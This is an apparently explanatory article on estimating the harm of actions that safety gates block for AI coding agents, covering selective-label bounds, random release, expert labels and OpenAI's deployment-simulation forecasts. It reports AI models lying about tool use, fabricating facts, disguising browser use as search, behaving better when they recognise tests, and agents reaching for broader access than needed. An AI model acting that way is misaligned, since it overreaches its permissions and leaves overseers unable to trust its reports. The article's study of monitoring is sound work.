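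Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, state the two conditions for such an adjustment. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is observed must be unrelated to what the outcome is. Second, every kind of case must have had some chance of having its outcome observed.

The first condition fails if the reviewer had information that is not in the log. Suppose the log is the same as in the table, but reviewers allowed the deletion of a data folder only when a colleague had told them about a second copy. Most of the other 480 data folders have no second copy, and deleting all 480 would do harm in 30% of cases. The true rate of harm is then 146 in 1,000, or 14.6%, but the adjusted estimate is still 5%. The log is identical in both situations, so it can't be used to tell them apart. *Robust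 Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that several existing methods assume that reviewers had no such information.

Hidden information doesn't distort the estimate if it is unrelated to the outcome. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Many of those judges may have been acting on details that didn't predict the outcome. But a developer who knows which backup is the last one can probably predict the outcome better than a judge guessing how a stranger will behave.

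An automatic gate has no hidden information if the log stores everything the gate received. It usually fails the second condition, because a fixed threshold gives each action a probability of either 0 or 1 of running. If the gate had blocked all 500 data folders, there would be no outcomes to weight. Human rules can have the same effect. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Claude Code's hard denials are similar. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, so a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

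### Bounds without assumptions

Without assuming anything about the blocked deletions, the company can still work out the lowest and highest possible harm rates. The rate is 0.2% (2 in 1,000) if none of the 800 would have caused harm, and 80.2% (802 in 1,000) if all of them would have. Liu and colleagues use bounds of this type, which follow the work of the economist Charles Manski, when they place no restriction on how the selection happened.

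The interval is as wide as the blocked share, here 80 percentage points. When users reject only 3% of permission prompts, as in Claude Code's manual mode, the interval for all commands is 3 points wide. For the rejected commands alone, the interval still runs from 0 to 100%.

Assumptions about the blocked deletions narrow the interval. The table treats the 1% among allowed deletions as exact.

| Assumption about the blocked deletions | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
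|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 80.2% |
| At least as risky as the allowed ones | 1% | 80.2% |
| Between one and ten times as risky | 1% | 8.2% |
| Between one and three times as risky | 1% | 2.6% |

The last interval is precise but misses the true 5%, because its assumption is too strong. The blocked deletions are in fact six times as risky as the allowed ones. But the company may not need a precise ratio. Blocking is worthwhile above a harm rate of 2%, so the company only has to decide whether the blocked deletions are more than twice as risky as the allowed ones, and people who know the work can often judge that.

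Differences between reviewers can narrow the interval with less guesswork. Suppose the company assigns deletions to two reviewers at random. The strict one allows 20%, of which 1% cause harm, and the lenient one allows 60%, of which 3% do. Random assignment gives them similar deletions, so the lenient reviewer's results apply to both groups. Between 0.6 × 3% = 1.8% and 1.8% + 40% = 41.8% of all deletions are therefore harmful. If the lenient reviewer also allows everything the strict one would, the extra 40% have a harm rate of (1.8% − 0.2%) / 0.4 = 4%. This holds whatever information the reviewers used, but it doesn't show how harmful the 40% that neither allows would be. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the nearly random assignment of cases to bail judges in New York City to correct for unseen outcomes, and their corrected algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately.

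Older records can also narrow the range of possible outcomes for blocked actions. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) start with an interval from 0 to 1 for each rejected case, then assume that the probability of an outcome, given the recorded features, can change only by a limited amount when the model changes. For example, if 6% of a certain kind of deletion caused harm when an earlier gate allowed them, and that rate can't have changed by more than 2 percentage points since, it is now between 4% and 8%. The paper uses such intervals to limit the damage from repeatedly retraining on accepted cases alone.

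Averages understate how much is missing if a few harms are far worse than the rest. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives bounds on the average loss in the worst cases. The worst 1% of the 200 recorded deletions are the two harmful ones, but the worst 1% of all 1,000 are ten deletions, all of which could be among the 800 blocked. Since the gate tends to block the actions that could do the most harm, the log may contain no examples of the largest losses. The paper also suggests choosing which outcomes to reveal by ranking groups of cases by how much uncertainty each would remove per dollar spent.

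### Why a fixed gate cannot find its own mistakes

Kilbertus and colleagues proved that outcomes collected under a faulty fixed rule can be insufficient to improve it. In their setting, a lender grants a loan whenever the predicted chance of repayment passes a threshold. If the lender's rule differs from the best possible rule for some share of applicants, then under mild conditions the rule that does best on the recorded outcomes performs worse than the best possible rule.

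Suppose the gate blocks an agent from deleting build folders, although these deletions are harmless. One predictor gives them a 0% chance of harm and another gives them 50%, and the two agree on everything else. Both fit the log equally well because it contains no outcomes for the blocked deletions. When the gate wrongly allows an action, harm eventually appears in the log, but a wrong block may last for years because the log never shows that the action was harmless.

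Kilbertus and colleagues propose adding chance to the decision. If every kind of case has a nonzero probability of being accepted, the best rule can be found from the outcomes, given enough data. Deciding by a fair coin would also work, but it would mean granting loans or releasing defendants at random, which they call unacceptable. An agent's safe actions can always run, because running them produces an outcome, so only decisions to block need an element of chance.

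One can evaluate a new rule from such data by weighting each recorded outcome by the new rule's probability of allowing the action, divided by the old rule's. If the old rule allowed a certain deletion with probability 0.05 and the new one would allow it with probability 0.5, the deletion's outcome gets a weight of 10. For a chain of actions, these ratios multiply, which makes old logs much harder to use for judging a new agent.

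### Releasing a random sample

Suppose the company takes a random 5% of the 800 deletions blocked each month, about 40, and runs them in a sandbox where it can undo any damage. Each deletion it runs represents 1/0.05 = 20 blocked deletions. On average, 2.4 of the sandboxed deletions cause harm, so the average estimate is 2.4 × 20 = 48 harmful deletions among the 800, which matches the true number.

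In any one month, though, the estimate can only be a multiple of 20, and its standard error is √(48 × 0.95 / 0.05), or about 30. In roughly one month out of twelve, no released deletion would cause harm and the estimate would be zero. Averaging over a year reduces the standard error to about 9. To reduce it to 10 in a single month, the company would have to release about a third of the blocked deletions.

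The release probability can vary, as long as the log records it. A company might release 1% of the half of blocked deletions that could do the most damage and 9% of the other half, which is still about 40 in total. This avoids some damaging accidents but makes the estimate less precise, because each harmful deletion released from the more damaging half now counts as 100. If each half has 24 harmful deletions, the standard error rises from 30 to about 51.

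Retries can make a blocked action more likely to be randomly released than intended. In the guardrail design of *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a blocked agent proposes a revised action from the same state, up to a fixed number of retries. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of release, an agent that proposed the same deletion 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting it released. The gate should make the random draw once per deletion and reuse the result for every later attempt.

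A sandbox also can't show whether anyone will miss a deleted file, because nobody goes looking for files in a copy of the system. For some deletions, the company can instead carry out the action in the real system and keep the deleted folder in quarantine for 60 days. Anyone who misses the folder can ask for it back, and the company can use that request as a label. If half of the undiscovered harms surface every 30 days, as assumed earlier, this would catch about three quarters of them.

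### How much to experiment

A company learns most from releasing an action when it has few recorded outcomes for that kind of action. Suppose an agent starts using a new kind of command, and the company thinks it is equally likely that the command never causes harm or causes harm 6% of the time. The average risk is 3%, above the 2% threshold, so a gate based only on the next command's risk would block it every time.

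Now suppose the company expects 1,000 such commands and lets them run until the first harm, then blocks the rest. If the command is harmless, the company saves 2,000 dollars of work that blocking would have lost. If the harm rate is 6%, the first harm arrives after about 17 commands, and the company loses 100 dollars after saving about 33. On average, the company gains roughly 970 dollars compared with blocking from the start. This policy works because a harm costs a known, modest amount and shows up at once. If harms surfaced months later, all 1,000 commands might run before the company noticed one.

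*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) proves that when cases look alike and the decision-maker values future rewards less than present ones, the best policy accepts a case if the estimated success rate exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts out lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, approaching the one that would apply if the true rate were known. For a gate, a new kind of command with an estimated harm rate of 3% might be worth allowing after ten outcomes, while the same estimate after 10,000 outcomes would justify a block.

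Under this policy, once the gate stops accepting a kind of command, it never starts again, because no new outcomes arrive to change the estimate. Unlucky early outcomes can therefore permanently block a safe kind of command, even though the policy is optimal on average. Wei shows that if the decision-maker instead cares equally about all future periods, every case should keep some chance of acceptance. So whether a permanent block is reasonable depends partly on how long the company expects to use the gate.

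Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, extended the method to cases with different features. A classifier produces the estimate, and refitting the classifier on resampled data indicates how uncertain that estimate is. Wei tested this on synthetic and real data, not on agents.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Many people would object to experimenting with irreversible actions at all. The invented figure of 100 dollars for the harm is an average, and a single deletion could destroy the only copy of a customer database. The customers would bear much of the loss without having agreed to the experiment.

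The arithmetic also supports the objection for actions that could cause very large losses. If one harm costs a million dollars and a block costs 2 dollars, blocking is cheaper on average whenever the harm rate is above 0.0002%. By the rule of three, the company would need 1.5 million runs without harm to show that the rate is lower. No realistic experiment would include that many, so running even a few of these actions would add risk without changing the decision to block them.

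The objection is much weaker for actions that someone can reverse. Refusing to experiment with those also has a downside, since 752 of the 800 blocked deletions in the example are harmless. Users may also bypass a gate that interrupts them too often. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards that bypass.

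A sensible policy is therefore to randomly release only blocked actions that the company can undo. Identifying them is difficult because calling an action reversible is itself a prediction. A safer test is a fact that software can check before the action runs, such as whether a recent backup exists and someone has successfully restored from it. Kilbertus and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the excluded actions, which have no chance of running. For those, the company has to rely on bounds or on people's judgement.

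### Asking experts what would have happened

An expert can examine a blocked action and estimate what it would have done. Doctors face a similar task with patients who have survived a cardiac arrest, because treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions with standard measures where the outcome is certain and, separately, against experts' guesses where it is not. A company could likewise report a predictor's accuracy on actions that ran and, as a separate figure, its agreement with experts on actions that were blocked.

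The harm a blocked action would have caused is much easier to judge in some cases than in others. In one of three incidents that Anthropic says auto mode prevented inside the company, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. An engineer can work out most of that damage from the command. In another, an agent that needed only read access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control. The harm from that would have depended on what the agent, or anyone who hijacked it, did next.

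Combining expert judgements with sandbox runs gives a better estimate than using either alone. Suppose experts judge all 800 blocked deletions, and the company also runs its random 5% in the sandbox. It can use the sandbox results to correct the experts' total, as PPI++ uses human labels to correct an AI grader. If the experts misjudge 2% of the deletions, the standard error falls from about 30 to about 17. Even at 2 dollars each, the 800 expert judgements a month would cost as much as the blocks themselves.

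De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed a cheaper source of labels, which is the cases on which experts always make the same decision. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded features.
2. Where the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of getting the decision that reveals the outcome, fill in the outcome that the experts' decision implies.
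3. Weight the remaining observed outcomes by the inverse of their probability of being observed.

The method was tested on 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome, whether the child is removed from the home within two years, is known only for investigated calls. The extra labels made little difference on the real data, because there were only a few calls that staff rejected with high consistency. In a partly simulated version with many such calls, a model trained only on observed outcomes did very badly on the unobserved ones, and tests on the observed cases did not reveal this.

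A more basic problem with using this method for a gate is that it treats the expert's decision as a prediction of the outcome. A reviewer may think a deletion will probably be fine but block it because a 6% risk of harm is too high. If reviewers consistently blocked all 800 deletions and the company labelled every one "harm", the estimated rate would be 80.2%, the upper end of the interval calculated without assumptions. Labels based on agreement suit only the actions that experts consider almost certain to do damage. For the rest, the company could ask the experts for a probability of harm.

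Experts can also agree on a wrong decision. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, extended the method to records in which only one expert saw each case, as in most companies' approval logs. They measured how much each expert influenced the model of human decisions, to distinguish a pattern that many experts share from the habit of one or two. But they warned that experts may share a mistaken belief or a bias, which can't be detected from observed data alone. In Anthropic's study, the paid testers agreed with each other most of the time, yet they approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

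### Running the task with and without the gate

The examples above compare a harmful deletion with no deletion. In practice, a blocked agent does something else, which may be safer, equally harmful or useless. The company therefore has to compare whole runs to measure a gate's effect.

*AgentGuard* (2026) tests a set of learned guardrails on a coding agent. Three reviewers compared 300 guarded runs with what the same agent did without the guardrails. In 129 runs, the guardrails prevented an abnormal action that occurred without them, and in 100 of these the agent still completed all its harmless work. But 55 runs lost some harmless work. At most 29 of them were among the 129, so at least 26 lost it without any gain in safety.

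In paired runs, an agent attempts the same task with and without the guard, so the outcome of a blocked action can be observed in the unguarded run. This requires test environments where accidents are acceptable, so it can't be done with live customer data. Agents also vary from run to run. If an agent makes a certain mistake in half of its attempts, a guard that does nothing will still appear to prevent it in a quarter of pairs. Repeating each task several times in both conditions reduces this error but multiplies the cost.

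### Other filters on the log

A gate is only one reason why outcomes are missing. Many actions never reach the records that analysts study:

- Users may have to agree to data collection. Firms with sensitive code are probably less likely to agree, and an accident there may also cost more.
- A safety system may select sessions for review. The harm rate among flagged sessions then depends on what triggers a flag as well as on how agents behave.
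- Users may choose their own permission mode, so the people and tasks in each mode differ.

The calculation for selective labels applies to each filter that leaves outcomes unrecorded. If 40% of sessions come from users who haven't agreed to data collection, then without assumptions about those sessions, the interval for the outcome rate across all sessions is at least 40 percentage points wide. Randomly releasing blocked actions in the other 60% doesn't reduce those 40 points.

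All three filters affect Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions, in which 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The sessions came only from accounts that had opted in to letting their data be used for training and analysis. Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it.

The flagging filter could produce the whole difference. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contain serious harm and get flagged. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged sessions are harmful. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands also raise flags, the share is 2.4%, even though the rate of harm across all sessions is the same. The filter could also make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is. If auto mode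 stops many dangerous commands before they raise a flag, its flagged sessions will mostly be the ones where it failed. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each mode had or how many it flagged, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Anthropic found the same pattern at every severity level it tested, so the result is less likely to depend on where the grader drew the line for serious harm. But this doesn't correct for who chose which mode or which sessions the system flagged.

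"Manual approval" may also involve less human review than the name suggests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Auto mode suspends such rules, so some of its advantage may come from that rather than from the classifier's decisions. But auto mode also lets agents work longer without interruption, so a session may contain more actions and more chances of an accident, which would make a per-session comparison unfair to auto mode.

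The study with 1,053 testers avoids these filters, and it has no missing outcomes because it planted the dangerous commands. It is better evidence that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do. But it can't show how often such commands occur in real work or how much harm auto mode prevents.

The change of default in August 2026 offers a better comparison, because customers on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in for a time. Anthropic could randomly sample all sessions on each plan, flagged or not, from before and after the change, and compare how the rate of serious harm changed on each. Grouping sessions by plan, rather than by the mode each user picked, would remove most of the effect of users' choices, provided nothing else changed on only one of the plans at the same time.

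## Using old logs to judge a new agent or a new rule

Suppose the company wants to replace its agent with a newer model or give the gate a new rule. It has a year of logs and wants to use them to estimate what would have happened if the new agent or rule had been in use that year. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, where a policy is anything that chooses actions, such as an agent or a gate.

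This is harder than estimating the harm rate of blocked deletions, because each step in a session depends on the earlier ones. If the new agent acts differently from the old one at step 3, the log from step 4 onwards describes a situation that the new agent might never have reached.

### Ratios that multiply over a session

Weighting the outcome of a single decision, as described earlier, takes one ratio of new to old probability. A whole session needs one ratio for every step:

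session weight = (new ÷ old probability at step 1) × (new ÷ old probability at step 2) × … × (new ÷ old probability at the last step)

The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel out, because a command has the same effects whichever agent sends it. If a session has two commands, and at each step the old agent had a 50% chance of choosing the recorded command and the new agent has an 80% chance, the session gets a weight of (0.8 / 0.5) × (0.8 / 0.5) = 2.56.

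Suppose the new agent always makes the same choice in a given situation, and the old agent made that choice 80% of the time. A 20-step session counts only if all 20 logged actions match the new agent's choices, which happens in 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of sessions. About 12 of 1,000 logged sessions remain, and each has to represent about 87 sessions. If the new agent would cause harm in 5% of its sessions, those 12 would more likely than not include no harmful ones. With 100-step sessions, the company would need billions of logged sessions to expect a single match.

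More sessions are usable when the estimate covers fewer steps. To estimate how often harm occurs by step 3, the analyst needs only the first three ratios, and 51% of sessions match through step 3.

A change to the gate alone is also easier to judge, because the agent's probabilities cancel and leave only the gate's. If the new and old gates would decide differently on 2% of actions, about 67% of 20-step sessions would run the same way under both. The new gate would change the other third, and the log can represent those changed sessions only if the old gate made some of its choices at random.

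### Effective sample size

Most agents choose partly at random, so few weights are exactly zero. Instead, a handful of sessions may carry nearly all the weight. Effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all 100 sessions have equal weight, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 of them have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 100, it is 199² / 10,099, or about 4.

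Small differences between agents compound with each step. Suppose each step offers two options, which the old agent picks equally often and the new agent picks 60% and 40% of the time. The effective sample size is about 46% of the log for 20-step sessions, but 2% for 100-step sessions. If the new agent instead picks the options 80% and 20% of the time, the effective sample size is 0.2% of the log for 20-step sessions.

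The ratios can be far more extreme in practice. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured them on four benchmarks in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, using test agents that took half their actions at random, and found that the session weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

The company may not be able to calculate the ratios. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that users of a model behind an API often can't see the probability it gives to a response. The probability of a text also differs from the probability of an action. Two agents may delete the same folder with differently written commands, so a ratio based on the exact text understates how much they agree.

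Reweighting is more practical when an agent chooses from a short menu and the analyst treats each turn separately. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied it to the logs of an AI health coach with seven users and 280 rated turns. At each turn, the coach could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and answer either briefly or in detail. The logs didn't record propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae trained a model to estimate them. Its estimates for the choice of tool had a calibration error of 0.157, or about 16 percentage points.

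Always using a tool got the best overall score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. But the 95% intervals overlapped, and never using a tool did slightly better on user satisfaction and an objective score, the two components that the paper also reports separately. The overall ranking therefore depended on how the components were weighted for different users. Always using a tool also appeared to reduce satisfaction by about 1.4 standard deviations among people with low health literacy and high confidence in their abilities. There were seven users in four groups, so that result may reflect one or two people. Ozolcer and Bae don't claim that their per-turn estimates give the value of a whole conversation.

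### The direct method and doubly robust estimation

The direct method predicts outcomes instead of reweighting them. The company lists the actions the new agent would take, scores each one with a predictor, and averages the scores. This needs no ratios, but any bias in the predictor also biases the estimate.

Doubly robust estimation uses the log to correct that bias:

estimate = average prediction for the new agent's actions + weighted average of (outcome − prediction) on the logged actions

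Suppose a model predicts that 3% of the new agent's deletions will cause harm. An analyst weights the logged deletions to resemble the new agent's and finds that harm was 1.5 percentage points more common than predicted. The doubly robust estimate adds this error to the prediction, giving 4.5%. The estimate is right on average if the predictions are right on average for every kind of action, because their errors then cancel out whatever the weights. It is also right on average if the weights are right, because the weighted errors then show how far off the predictions are. But both the predictions and the weights can be wrong, in which case the estimate may be wrong too.

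The correction can fail when the two agents differ a lot. Xiang and colleagues show that nearly all the ratios may then be close to zero, so a realistic sample removes almost none of the predictor's bias. Leaving out these weights gives prediction-powered inference, the method behind PPI++. This works if the labels come from the new agent, but labels from the old agent work only if the predictor's average error is the same for both agents.

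Their own method replaces the ratios with weights based on meaning. It converts every response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar meanings are close together. It then gives larger weights to old responses that are close to many of the new model's responses. In simulated data with little overlap between the two models, the method had a lower average error than the alternatives.

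How similar two agent commands are in meaning may be a poor guide to how similar their outcomes will be. Liu and colleagues warn that two observations that differ only in a negation can be close together in a space organized by meaning but lead to very different results. Similarly, a command that deletes "backups-old" is very similar to one that deletes "backups", but the two delete different data.

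### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared these methods on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Five versions of a chatbot answered every prompt. The old policy was Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were an exact copy of it, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a version that gave deliberately unhelpful answers.

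A cheap grader, GPT-4.1 nano, and GPT-5 each scored all the answers, and the researchers treated GPT-5's scores as the truth. They then tested how often each method put a pair of versions in the right order, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Reweighting the old model's answers | 38% |
| Reweighting with stabilised weights | 47% |
| Grader's raw scores for new answers | 91% |
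| Calibrated scores for new answers | 94% |
| Doubly robust, with stabilised weights and calibrated scores | 94% |

The calibration used isotonic regression on a sample of answers that had both scores. It also accounted for answer length, because AI graders often favour long answers.

Reweighting failed even though the effective sample size was high after the weights were stabilised. For the three versions that differed from the old model, it was below 1% of the log at first. Stabilising the weights, which smooths out extreme values, raised it to between 82% and 95%. At 95%, the weights vary by only about 23% around their average, so the estimate for a new model is close to the plain average of the log, which is the old model's own score. A high effective sample size can therefore mean that smoothing has removed most of the information about how the models differ.

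The grader's raw scores ranked the models well, but in 50 repetitions their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true score. The typical error was 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 20 times the standard error. The intervals accounted for random sampling but not for the grader's bias. Calibrating the scores and accounting for uncertainty in the calibration raised the share of intervals that contained the true score to about 95%.

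These results come from single chatbot answers and use another AI model's opinion as the ground truth. They don't show that calibrated scoring would work as well for harmful actions by agents, where a grader may never see the damage.

### Coverage

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure of reweighting mainly to poor coverage. If the old model rarely gave the kind of answer the new model usually gives, no choice of weights can supply the missing outcomes.

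They measure coverage as the share of the old model's answers that would count as typical for the new model. The new model's typical answers are the 90% of its own answers to which it assigns the highest probability per word. They recommend against reweighting when coverage is below 70%.

| New version | Effective sample size before and after stabilising | Coverage | Increase in the minimum standard error |
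|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26% → 99% | 80% | 1.9 times |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% → 95% | 49% | 61 times |
| Larger model | 0.7% → 82% | 19% | 24 times |
| Unhelpful version | 0.4% → 85% | 26% | 38 times |

The last column comes from a lower limit on the standard error, which has three factors:

standard error ≥ (noise / √n) × (α / √β) × mismatch

Here n is the number of logged answers, α is the share of the new model's answers that are typical (0.9 by definition), and β is the coverage. The mismatch factor is 1 if the two models spread their answers the same way within the typical region, and larger otherwise.

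According to this formula, coverage of 19% roughly doubles the standard error, since 0.9 / √0.19 is about 2.1. The rest of the 24-fold increase comes from mismatch. The version with a different system prompt had much better coverage than the larger model but a larger total increase. So a developer who checks only whether the old log contains the right kinds of action could still get a useless estimate, because the log may contain them in very different proportions.

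The probabilities were also unreliable. The clone was identical to the old model, so its effective sample size before stabilising should have been close to 100%. It was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't fully separate the effects of these errors from the effects of poor coverage. They suggest that reweighting may still work for short outputs, small changes or a choice between a few tools.

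### Checking the grader on the new agent

The direct method doesn't require overlap between the models' answers, but the calibrated grader must stay accurate on the new model. Landesberg and Narayan propose auditing this by collecting about 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new model and testing whether the average difference between the label and the calibrated score is zero. If it isn't, the developer should recalibrate with labels for that model or decline to state its absolute score.

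In the experiment, the clone, the larger model and the version with a different system prompt passed. The unhelpful version failed because the calibrated grader overrated its answers by 0.31 on average. It still ranked last, so the overrating affected only its absolute score.

Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that passing the audit doesn't rule out errors that cancel out. For example, a grader could overestimate the risk of test runs and underestimate the risk of deletions. A random sample of 200 actions from the invented month would also include only about one harmful action, so the company would have to oversample risky actions and correct for the oversampling.

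Oversampling can also distort the calibration. In a separate test with pairs of answers, calibrated scores had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier. But the smaller error depended on the calibration sample having the same mix of outcomes as the test data. When positive cases made up 30% of the calibration sample and about 51% of the test data, the calibrated estimate was too low by 0.14, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remained almost unbiased. A calibration sample of mostly harmful cases would bias the estimated harm rate upwards.

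### Deployment Simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses old conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour. OpenAI published the method in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and discard what followed.
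2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader, count each kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

This is a form of the direct method, using real situations from the log and new replies. It avoids the multiplying ratios because the new model makes only one reply per conversation. Our company could similarly give the new agent the first part of each logged session and ask for its next action. If it agrees with the old agent 80% of the time, the log already contains an outcome for 80% of these single actions, compared with 1.2% of whole sessions. The company could run the other 20% of actions in a sandbox. But this tests the new agent only in situations that the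 old agent reached, so it would miss problems in situations that only the new agent gets into.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts used in their main analysis after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool use.

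In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among the kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. With other kinds of misbehaviour included, the simulation was right about 84% of large changes. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

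Models also seemed to treat the simulation like real use. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make forecasts of its bad behaviour too low.

### Forecasts that were worse than the old rate

The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They were better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies.

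| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the old rate could not have shown. But it predicted that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts half as often as GPT-5.2, when it actually did so more often. That error alone made the simulation's average score worse than the old rate's, though excluding the worst case after seeing the results isn't a fair test.

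The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 21 and had the direction wrong. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The simulation was more useful for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed. Its forecasts were more accurate than the old rate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. Developers don't know beforehand which rates will change, but they could treat a large forecast change as a reason to investigate, without assuming that the other rates will stay the same.

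### Why the environment mattered more than the prompts

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Any difference between that simulation and GPT-5.4's real behaviour had to come from the simulated environment. They then measured the effect of older prompts by comparing that simulation with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations.

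The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

Old prompts probably mattered less because people want much the same things from a new chatbot as from its predecessor. But a faulty environment can affect every reply that depends on it. For example, if the browser tool behaves differently in the simulation, the simulation may miss most calculator hacking, however well the prompts match.

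This balance could change if people start using a model for new kinds of work. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced OpenAI's private logs with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. But for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure probably reflects a few extreme cases, because the same post gives an average error of a factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, including those six. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it offers little evidence about models that use tools for long tasks.

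Even recent logs can't be used to forecast very rare behaviour. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The main study also left out business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, where some of the most serious mistakes may happen.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Generating the next reply is harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to forecast.

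Williams and colleagues used another language model to invent the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could return the recorded result if the new agent made the same call
- a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run some commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
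- read-only access to network services

GPT-5.4 was then given pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, about the same as guessing.

However, a simulated session can be realistic without being accurate. A simulator could return a believable success message for a deletion that would really have failed, and the judge couldn't tell. The original session is also less helpful when the new agent takes different actions, which is when the company most needs the simulation.

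The researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. This is an easier test than forecasting a different model, because the same model will often repeat the actions in the log.

### Learned simulators

Liu and colleagues train a simulator on the old agent's sessions alone. It is a world model like those used as guardrails, but its purpose is to estimate the new agent's average score. A simulated session runs as follows:

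1. The simulator presents a situation to the new agent as numbers that the agent can read in place of text.
2. The agent chooses an action.
3. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in stages, generates a numerical summary of what the agent would see next.
4. Other parts of the simulator predict the reward and whether the session has ended. If it hasn't, the cycle repeats.

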